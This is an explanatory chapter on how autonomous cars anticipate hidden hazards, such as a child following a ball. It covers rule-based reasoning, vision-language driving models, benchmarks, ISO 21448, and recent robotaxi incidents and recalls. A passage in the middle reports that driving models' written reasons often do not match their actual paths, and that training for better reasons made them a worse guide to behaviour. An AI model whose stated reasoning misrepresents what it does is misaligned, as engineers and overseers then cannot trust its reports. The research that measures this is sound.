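The program in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* also uses answer set programming, and keeps track of a car after another car hides it. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020) describe a fuller version in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*. In effect, they hand-coded something that babies know at a few months old, that hidden objects continue to exist.

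For each frame of video, the program does the following:

1. Predict where each object that it has been tracking should now be.
2. Match these predictions to the objects that the vision network has just detected.
3. For any tracked object without a match, consider possible explanations: it may have gone behind something, or the network may have missed it. The program allows the first explanation only if the two objects overlap in the picture.
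4. Choose the combination of matches and explanations that fits the evidence best.

*Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when a driver sees a ball and concludes that somebody threw it. In tests on the KITTI driving dataset, adding abduction to a tracking program reduced the number of times it confused one car with another from 1,097 to 165. An overall accuracy score, which also counts missed objects and false detections, rose from 45.7% to 50.5% for cars and from 28.7% to 32.6% for pedestrians.

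These figures measure how well the program follows objects through a video. Suchan and colleagues also wrote a rule that warns when a hidden object is likely to reappear in front of the car, but they did not measure how often the warnings were correct or whether a car would slow down in time. The rule would never warn about a child who has been behind a van all along, because the program has never tracked her.

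The method is also slow when a scene contains many objects. The program handled about 34 frames per second on the KITTI driving dataset, which is fast enough for driving, but it took about four seconds per frame in an artificial test with 100 objects. A busy street outside a school could easily contain dozens of people and vehicles.

### Where hand-written rules run out

The best-known attempt to write down common sense in general is Cyc, which had been going for 35 years when Gunning reviewed it. He calls it impressive but says it never became a generally useful source of common sense, mainly because its concepts are too rigid. A logical symbol either applies or does not, even when the human concept it represents has unclear boundaries. A rule about balls in the road has this problem. Someone has to decide whether it covers a balloon, a rolling orange or a flat football blown out of the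 gutter, and every answer adds another exception.

Collecting more facts doesn't solve this. Gunning also describes NELL, a program that had been reading the web since 2010 and had gathered 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score. It could look up answers but do little reasoning with them.

The driving rules also leave out how likely things are. The ball rule above gives the same result whether the chance of a child is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, but a planner needs that number to decide how much to slow down. Suchan and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of uncertainty is "naive" and suggest adding probabilities to the logic.

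Rules seem to work best when they describe a broad pattern without naming the object. Kimbrell and colleagues wrote a rule that if several vehicles change lanes at the same place with no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the lane, even if the car's own cameras can't see it. In simulated traffic, a vision network alone found a stopped vehicle in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on the recording. Adding the rule raised this to 100%, but every recording contained both an obstruction and vehicles steering around it, so the rule could hardly fail. The rule also wouldn't help on a quiet street with no other drivers to learn from.

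Kimbrell and colleagues' results do not support their claim to have proved that a car can reach 100% accuracy and drive itself anywhere if common-sense rules are added to its perception. Their system missed about two-thirds of the animals in the animal tests, and in one of the traffic-light tests it was right only 41% of the time, up from 35% without the rules.

A newer idea is to have a language model write the rules. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude produce more than a thousand rules, covering topics such as weather, cyclists and night driving. One sensible, general rule is that the car should slow down when it cannot see the cross traffic.

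Azarafza and colleagues could use only about 100 of the rules in CARLA, because the others depended on things the simulator could not show or do, such as sounding the horn. A real car has a similar limitation, since a rule about a dog lead is useless unless the perception system can detect one. They used the language model only in advance because they considered it too slow and too likely to make things up to use in a moving car. The car therefore cannot consult it about a precursor that none of the rules covers.

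## What vision-language models know about road hazards

A *vision-language model* is a neural network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. The web contains many stories, road safety leaflets and photo captions in which a child runs after a ball, and a model trained on enough of them has very probably learned the connection without anyone writing a rule for it. It may also have learned weaker associations, such as between empty pushchairs and children or dog leads and dogs, that a developer of driving software might never think to list.

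The model divides both pictures and text into small units called *tokens*. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model built on a vision-language model, gives the example of a 448-by-280-pixel picture that becomes 160 tokens, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, picking each from those that its training has made likely to follow the picture, the question and the answer so far. If the picture shows a ball bouncing out from between parked cars and the question is what may happen next, words about a child become likely.

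A model could know all about children and balls and still miss a ball that takes up too few pixels. A football is about 22 centimetres across. At 20 metres, roughly the distance a human driver needs to stop from 25 mph, it would be about two pixels wide in a picture of that size from a camera with a 120-degree view, and about nine pixels wide from one with a 30-degree view. Alpamayo-R1 uses one camera of each kind.

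### Three routes to the brakes

What the model knows about children helps only if it changes the car's speed or position. One way to arrange this is to have the vision-language model advise a faster planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this kind with three main parts:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other information for quick decisions.
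- A *driving VLM*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and its own driving data, interprets camera pictures of rare or complicated scenes.
- A *world decoder* takes in the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes past it may be clear, so the car has no geometric reason to stop, but the driving VLM can prompt it to turn round or take another route. The VLM could warn the car about a child in the same way. Slides that Waymo presented in 2026 list text and reasons among the driving VLM's outputs.

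A planner needs such a warning in a form it can use. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes an earlier method, Language as Cost, in which a vision-language model names the hazards in a picture and software marks them on a map. The penalty for driving is highest at the hazard and falls with distance, so the planner keeps away. If a ball rolls out from between parked cars, the penalty would have to be highest at the gap between them, because the ball itself is harmless. A planner that works with probabilities could instead raise its estimate of the chance that a child is behind the cars.

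The second route is a *vision-language-action model*, which produces both reasoning and a path. Alpamayo-R1 and Waymo's research model EMMA are two examples. EMMA writes a four-part rationale before its path, according to *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions that Wayve's LINGO-2 can also produce a commentary along with a path.

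Developers can also use a vision-language model only in training, without installing it in the car. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a driving program learned by trial and error in simulators while an unmodified vision-language model supplied a signal that danger was coming. The signal helped when the camera showed the hazard well in advance, such as an obstacle on a racetrack. It made no difference, or did slight harm, when other vehicles approached from a hidden area. Unlike those vehicles, a child following a ball would be preceded by a visible warning, but the signal could help only if the model connected the ball with a child.

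### How Alpamayo-R1 plans a path

*Alpamayo-R1* gives an unusually full account of how the second kind of system works. Each time the model plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Convert the recent pictures and the car's own motion into tokens. The experiments used the two front cameras.
2. Pass the tokens to Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. It writes a short reason, for example that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.
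3. Pass the reason and the rest of the input to a smaller network, the *action expert*. This starts from random accelerations and curves and refines them over a few rounds, a technique called *flow matching*.
4. Convert the result into a path, with one point for every tenth of a second.

The training data came from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. NVIDIA also prepared about 700,000 clips with written reasons for the driver's actions. People labelled some of them, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. A labeller looks for causes only in the two seconds before the driver acted, and uses the next six seconds to identify what the driver did. This prevents the labeller from explaining a decision by something that happened later. If a driver braked after a ball rolled into the road but before a child appeared, the labeller would have to give the ball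 as the reason.

However, the dataset may not include such a clip. NVIDIA chose clips that showed any of 16 kinds of situation, including a red light, a speed bump, a vehicle cutting in and a pedestrian who needs the car to give way. None of the 16 covers slowing down for somebody who is not yet visible. Labellers could name a ball as a cause, because the list of causes is open-ended, but the fixed list of driving decisions has no obvious entry for slowing down in case a person appears.

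The labelling rules also count vague advice, such as being cautious and watching out for something, as a fault. This makes sense for most driving, because the text must then include a specific action and cause. But being cautious and watching out fairly describes what a good driver does on seeing a ball.

Training a model to imitate human drivers creates a further problem, since even experienced drivers often miss early signs of a hazard. If a driver ignores a ball and no child follows, the recording makes ignoring balls look like good driving. The model's knowledge from the web would have to outweigh such examples.

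The published results show that written reasons improve driving in general. In difficult recorded situations, the model's paths were closer to the human driver's than those of a version trained to produce only paths. The average error over six seconds, counting the best of six attempts, fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle in city traffic without anyone having to intervene, but it doesn't give the mileage. The example it illustrates is a stop at a red light.

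### Tests of anticipation

*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) introduces PotentialRiskQA, a dataset close to what the ball example needs. Its driving videos are marked with the time when a precursor appears and the time when the danger itself does. The paper's example of a precursor is another vehicle braking unexpectedly, which suggests a hazard that the camera cannot see. Several vision-language models were trained to name the precursor, infer the risk from it and suggest what the car should do. After training, most of them claimed fewer risks that the scene did not support. Using what they had learned also improved planned paths on NAVSIM, a test based on recorded driving.

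*RiskCueBench* (2026) is a broader test in which models have to infer danger from early signs in 1,648 videos of protests, car crashes, arson and cruise ship collisions. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) uses 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh, and models have to identify the type of hazard, its timing and severity, and the right defensive response. All the models tested were weak at anticipating hidden or developing risks. A still picture makes the task harder because it cannot show whether a ball is rolling.

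The most detailed results come from *SENSE-VAD*, by Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026). They made 108 clips from a driver's viewpoint, nearly all in simulators, to test whether software notices trouble that depends on how people relate to one another. The 15 types of trouble include a child running away from a guardian, a child temporarily hidden from the car and a dog leaving its owner. For each type, they also made a normal scene, such as a child walking calmly beside the guardian.

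One study tested 11 existing programs for detecting unusual events in video. Each program's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen abnormal frame as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The best program, which used no language model, scored 57.15%. The programs that used language or vision-language models scored between about 40% and 51%, though some of those models were fairly old.

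The researchers then put four questions to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, about single frames from the clips. The table shows how often its answer reported something abnormal:

| Question | Abnormal frames | Normal frames |
|---|---|---|
| What are the important objects? | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| What will each person or vehicle do next? | 27.3% | 42.5% |
| What should the car do now, and why? | 63.6% | 81.2% |
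| Is anything dangerous or unusual? | 100% | 100% |

A useful detector would have high figures in the middle column and low ones in the right column. This model could not distinguish the two kinds of frame, and its output was always "yes" when it was asked whether anything was dangerous.

Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz conclude that the model identifies the people but misses how they relate to one another. This is plausible, but the test cannot fully establish it, because a single frame often doesn't show whether a child is running away from an adult or playing with one. The model is also small, and much larger ones may do better, but they would be harder to run in a car.

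The main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how well a driver would do on the same clips. Crundall's black-screen test would allow a fairer comparison, because researchers could give people and models the same clips and questions.

A driving test comes closer to measuring whether a car would protect the child. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that Poutine, a model that reasons before it plans, came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end driving from camera images. This is encouraging for rare situations in general, but it does not show whether the model slows down for someone out of sight.

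### Raising the danger without being asked

A person who asks a model what might follow a ball into the road has already picked out the ball for it. Similarly, asking about danger in the *SENSE-VAD* experiment seems to have been enough to make the model report a danger. A car cannot rely on such questions, because nobody knows in advance which object to ask about.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes the general instruction that Alpamayo gets every time, which is to write its reasoning about the driving and then produce a path. The model therefore has to mention a ball without being asked about it, in a sentence or two that may also have to cover a traffic light or the car in front.

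Driving models sometimes fail to mention even people in plain view. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, on simulated roads with a single pedestrian or other feature. When the pedestrian was in the car's lane and more than 20 metres away, the model's text mentioned the pedestrian about 76% of the time, compared with about 39% for ORION, another driving model. A ball at the same distance is much smaller, and it matters because someone out of view may run after it.

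Training a model to name precursors, as PotentialRiskQA does, should make it more likely to name one without a prompt. But the main reason for using a vision-language model is to handle precursors that are missing from the training data, and it is not yet known whether this training helps with those.

### False alarms

A model may warn of the child only because it warns of everything. According to *Don't Fool Me Twice*, systems that query a vision-language model for hazards at regular intervals tend to list everything that looks dangerous, then send a robot on detours around objects that pose no threat to it.

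In the earlier example of 10 billion passes by parked cars, a ball came out before 20 of the collisions, and each gentle slowdown added about 1.5 seconds. If a model recognised all 20 warnings but also raised a false alarm at one gap in 1,000, the false alarms would add about 174 days of delay, or nearly nine days for each collision prevented. A car that slows down only for balls would add just 25 minutes per collision prevented, while one that slows down at every gap would add almost 50 times as much delay as the model. The model would lose its advantage over slowing down at every gap once it raised a false alarm at about one gap in 20.

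So the model can be useful even if it is wrong far more often than it is right. But the small model in the *SENSE-VAD* experiment reported trouble in at least 42% of normal frames, whichever question it was given. That rate is per frame rather than per gap, and a car could wait for several warnings in a row before slowing down, but a rate that high would still make it drive very slowly on every street.

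False alarms can also stop a car completely. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban road in the CARLA simulator. The model generated text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. When they replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The simulator's graphics probably contributed to the false alarms, because NVIDIA had trained the model on real roads.

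### Whether the words steer the car

That result suggests that the text controls the car, at least in an unfamiliar simulator. Other experiments disagree about how strong the effect is.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with their own text and left all other inputs unchanged. On an empty city street, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path that Alpamayo 1.5 planned for the next two seconds by about 35 centimetres on average. When they kept supplying the sentence during the drive, the car covered about 15 metres less in 5.9 seconds. An instruction to accelerate made the planned path slightly longer.

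ORION's text also affected its path, but the text's meaning seemed not to matter. Shuffling the words of a passage that slowed the car had almost no effect on the result. Replacing the passage with the word "depicts", repeated, slowed the car almost twice as much as the original passage did.

When a model's text closely controls its driving, a false reassurance could be as harmful as a missed warning. The researchers put a pedestrian in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and supplied text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three out of four. It had always stopped when the model wrote its own text. With the false text, it still stopped for a car blocking the lane, which is larger and easier to see.

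*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, finding no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo 1.5's path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues got a result in between in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They changed the meaning of the text, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the path was clear, and compared the change in the path with the effect of blanking out the cameras. They also subtracted the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. ORION and another driving model, AutoVLA, responded more to whether there was any normal text than to its meaning.

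The most likely explanation is that the text has a modest influence when the pictures are clear and familiar, and a larger one otherwise. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn that the simulator probably weakened Alpamayo's vision and so exaggerated the effect of the text, whereas Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving. When a child is hidden, the pictures show little direct evidence of danger, so the text might matter more than on an ordinary road. None of these experiments seems to have tested a hazard that was still out of sight.

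Another check is whether the car does what its text describes. Manalu and colleagues looked at scenes where the text mentioned moving left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This measure probably undercounts matches for small movements within a lane, because a car that moves slightly left on a road bending right will still end up on the right.

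Yu and colleagues avoided much of that problem by having people judge 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. In 50 of them, the text was unreliable, usually because it described something the pictures did not support. The path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. Yu and colleagues built software to detect mismatches as the car drives, but it raises many false alarms.

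NVIDIA had tried to solve this problem with a training step. Before that step, Alpamayo-R1's stated reasons matched its planned path in 62% of cases, by the company's own measure. Rewarding the model only for better reasons improved the reasons but lowered agreement to 53%, so training a model to explain itself well can evidently make its explanations a worse guide to what it does. Rewarding both better reasons and agreement raised agreement to 85%.

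A silly written reason doesn't harm the child if the car slows down, but it makes the text a poor way for engineers to check whether the system predicts that a child may appear. When the text and the car's path are only loosely connected, engineers have to test what the car does.

### Whether the model is fast enough

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path on a powerful graphics card. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 milliseconds, and the action expert takes about 9. If the model also wrote out the path token by token, the total would be 312 milliseconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in 99 milliseconds, 0.8 metres of it during the reasoning. That extra distance would matter in an emergency stop, but it is small compared with the distance that slowing early can save.

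According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. Waymo uses them for high-level "hints" and leaves immediate control to faster software. For a hazard like a child following a ball, the weak spatial awareness may be the greater problem, because a warning is much more useful if it identifies where the child might enter the road.

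A slow vision-language model can still be useful, because anticipating a hazard leaves more time than reacting to it. Suppose a ball appears two seconds before the child, and the car is doing 25 mph and brakes gently, at 2 m/s². If it starts braking at once, it will be doing about 16 mph when the child appears. If it has to wait a second for the model's output, it will be doing just over 20 mph. From that speed, with the quick braking assumed earlier, it could stop within 8 metres, compared with 11 metres if it had not slowed at all. But if the child appears only a second after the ball, the model's output comes too late, and the car has to rely on its faster software.

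### What is known to run on public roads

NVIDIA's tests show that a car can drive in real traffic with a model that writes out its reasons. Waymo provides better evidence about cars in daily service, but this is mostly the company's own description. Waymo says its largest models are too big to run in a vehicle, so it trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The onboard system has the same general structure as the large one, but Waymo does not say how much of the driving VLM's general knowledge the smaller models keep.

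Waymo trains the parts of its driving system together, but it also has them produce lists of objects that engineers can inspect, and a separate program checks every planned path against the laws of physics and traffic rules. This design is consistent with two reports that can seem contradictory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained end to end now controls Waymo's commercial fleet, as in Tesla's and Wayve's vehicles. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company says that "pure end-to-end systems" do not meet its safety standard.

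That check would probably not help with the ball, because a path that passes the gap at 25 mph on a 25 mph street breaks no rule and hits nothing on the list of objects. The models that propose the path would have to propose a more cautious one.

Waymo's published examples, a burning vehicle and a police officer directing traffic by hand, both involve something unusual in plain view. The company does not seem to have published how often the driving VLM changes a car's speed, or whether an early sign of a hazard, such as a ball in the road, would make it do so.

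Waymo's cars still misread some situations that depend on general knowledge. Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz report that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which they missed signs closing a ramp and drove into motorway construction zones. The incidents do not show which part of the system failed, but a closed ramp is the kind of scene a vision-language model ought to help with.

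Waymo described the driving VLM publicly in December 2025, about a month before the Santa Monica collision. The company has not said whether the model was running in the car involved, or whether it produced any warning about the school, the time of day or the queue.

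## Unlikely events and events nobody listed

A child following a ball into the road is rare but foreseen, because developers have known about the example for years and can stage it on a closed track with a dummy. An unforeseen situation is one they never listed, so they have no rule or test for it.

A car can also mishandle a hazard that its developers listed. They may know that roads flood and train the software to detect water, and the car may still drive into a flood. Engineers can simulate rare hazards, and they can correct the software once they know it has mishandled one. In a situation nobody listed, the car has only its general caution, whatever it has learned that carries over, and its *fallback*, which is what it does when it cannot safely continue by itself. It might stop, hand control to a person on board or contact a remote assistant.

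### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448 calls the weakness in the design a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. If a car's software does not connect balls with children, that is the functional insufficiency, and a ball rolling out ahead of a child is the triggering condition.

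The standard sorts *scenarios*, which are described sequences of road events, by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. It calls the scenarios that the system handles unsafely "hazardous".

| | Safe with this system | Unsafe with this system |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A ball rolls out, and tests confirm that the car slows down | A ball rolls out, and tests show that the car carries on at 25 mph |
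| Unknown | Something nobody thought of, which the car happens to handle | Something nobody thought of, which the car handles badly |

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude them. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and a great deal of driving. They can never show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

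The grid does not classify scenarios by how rare they are. A ball in the road and a pedestrian at a crossing are both known scenarios, though cars encounter the pedestrian far more often. How often a scenario occurs matters only when developers estimate its risk.

The grid is harder to apply when developers know about a scenario but are wrong about how their car handles it. Waymo knew about stopped school buses, but a software update in autumn 2025 made its cars drive past some of them, and the company took weeks to identify the fault. Any update can make a safe scenario unsafe, and until somebody notices, the developers know as little about the danger as if they had never listed the scenario.

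### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2019 and based on the car's data, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

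The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have helped, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

With the quick, hard braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance tables, a car at that speed needs about 32 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking at least about 1.6 seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause to prevent needless braking, which left 0.2 seconds, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver, who was the fallback, had been looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

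People often cross roads away from crossings, so the situation was neither rare nor hard to foresee. Everyone at Uber must have known that pedestrians do this, but the software didn't account for it. Knowing about a hazard, or documenting it, protects people only once the car's behaviour reflects it.

### Water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept it into a creek. Waymo had evidently listed this hazard, since the software could detect such water. Slowing down was right, but the car should then have stopped.

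Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. A month later, another empty robotaxi got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to Claims Journal, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, and Waymo relies partly on those alerts. The company then suspended its Atlanta service.

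Keeping cars off the road is a sensible precaution when somebody can predict the hazard. It would be more dependable for school drop-off than for thunderstorms, because drop-off times are much easier to predict.

### Closed lanes, before and after the fix

Construction zones caused a longer run of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more robotaxis entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

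In Phoenix, the cars apparently had no fallback to use, because the software had not recognised that anything was wrong. A car that ignored a ball would have no fallback for the same reason.

Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote assistants to help more once a car was inside a zone. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

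Robotaxis then entered closed freeway lanes another eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways and barred them from driving there. Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

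Closed lanes were among the most thoroughly documented hazards on Waymo's list by the time of the later entries, but this was evidently not enough to prevent them. The later entries may have had different causes from the earlier ones.

### School buses and a wrong answer

School buses stop to pick up and drop off children every school day, so rarity doesn't explain a car's failure to wait for one. NHTSA's first investigation concerns an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that a robotaxi on a side street stopped for the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and continued along its other side.

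Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. An update dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. The software was following a reasonable rule, not to obstruct buses, when it should have followed the more important rule to stay stopped for them. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

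Blad reported in January 2026 that the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes and Atlanta's schools nine. Most of the incidents in the NHTSA review that The Straits Times covered came after the correction, but this is poor evidence that the correction made the cars worse. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the review covered nearly a year after the correction. At least one of the later incidents also had another cause, and others may have too.

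That incident took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

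The car's first response was correct, and the remote assistant made it worse. The assistant was in another state and had less reason than the car to be certain, although engineers usually rely on remote humans for the common sense that the software lacks. The drivers of five other vehicles at the scene also made the mistake of passing the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said what the assistant could see.

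A developer could make the design safer by requiring a second opinion before a car overrides its own detection of a stop arm. If the assistant wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer behind a bus, but a wrong "no" means the car drives past children.

### A thousand cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote assistants before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind and the cars waited in the road.

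*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. However, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) puts the local fleet at only about 1,000 cars. If so, SFCTA's description cannot be right, and many cars must have stalled more than once. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

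Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the software treats each car as independent.

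Waymo had planned for dark signals, but it seems not to have planned for so many confirmation requests at once. It said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Stopping to check is cautious when one car does it at one junction, but hundreds of cars doing it together create a new hazard that no test of a single car would reveal.

Waymo has since arranged to notify the whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting anyone. This removes a human check, but the mistake in Austin suggests that the check wasn't very useful.

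### Was anything truly unforeseen?

The best candidate for an event nobody listed is a rolling roadblock on a California freeway. In this manoeuvre, a police car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which clears a stretch of road ahead. In November 2026, a robotaxi tried to pass one. Rivers says that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

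In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down because a police officer swerving with the lights on probably wanted other drivers to stay back. This is one driver's recollection, but it describes someone handling an unfamiliar situation by reasoning about what another driver wanted. Waymo has not said whether its engineers had listed the manoeuvre, but they could have, since highway patrols use it routinely.

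Another November recall involved an unlisted variation on a listed hazard. Waymo's engineers had certainly considered police officers directing traffic, since the company uses one as an example of what its vision-language model can interpret. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a robotaxi followed an officer's directions but then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer from view. The officer's instructions presumably still applied, but the software seems to have stopped taking the officer into account once it could no longer detect them, much like a system that loses track of a ball once it has rolled under a car. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

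| Case | Had the developers listed it? | What the fallback did |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | The software made no allowance for it | The safety driver was not watching |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | The cars stopped, then moved off too soon |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Dark signals, yes; the surge in requests, apparently not | The cars stopped and blocked traffic |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Yes | The car stopped, and a remote assistant wrongly cleared it to go |
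| San Antonio flood, 2026 | Yes | The car slowed down but did not stop |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Yes | The cars kept going, at least in Phoenix |
| Rolling roadblock, 2026 | Not known | The police held the car back |

Most of these cases are ordinary hazards that the cars handled wrongly, but they are not a fair sample, so they don't show that developers should worry less about unforeseen hazards. A failure leads to a recall when it happens repeatedly, and to a citation when it breaks a law, so both are more likely to involve known hazards. If a car does something dangerous once, in a situation nobody has listed, there may be no public record of it unless somebody gets hurt.

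### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven a long way without a certain kind of event. A simple calculation, the *rule of three*, shows how common the event could still be. If the chance of the event in any one mile is *p*, then:

chance of no events in n miles = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest plausible value of *p*, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%. For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to:

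p = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one fleet in 20 would drive n miles without the event. After 200 million miles without the event, for example, the fleet's operator can be 95% confident that it happens less than 1.5 times per 100 million miles. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. One event in n miles would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

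Human drivers in the United States are hard to match on rare outcomes such as deaths. There are roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which is rarely true of a fleet whose software keeps changing. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The update that caused the school bus fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so those earlier miles could not have revealed the fault. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week.

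For a particular hazard, counting encounters makes more sense than counting miles. If a fleet encountered 30 balls, each closely followed by a child, and hit nobody, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 such encounters without a collision. No company seems to have published how many of these encounters its cars have had.

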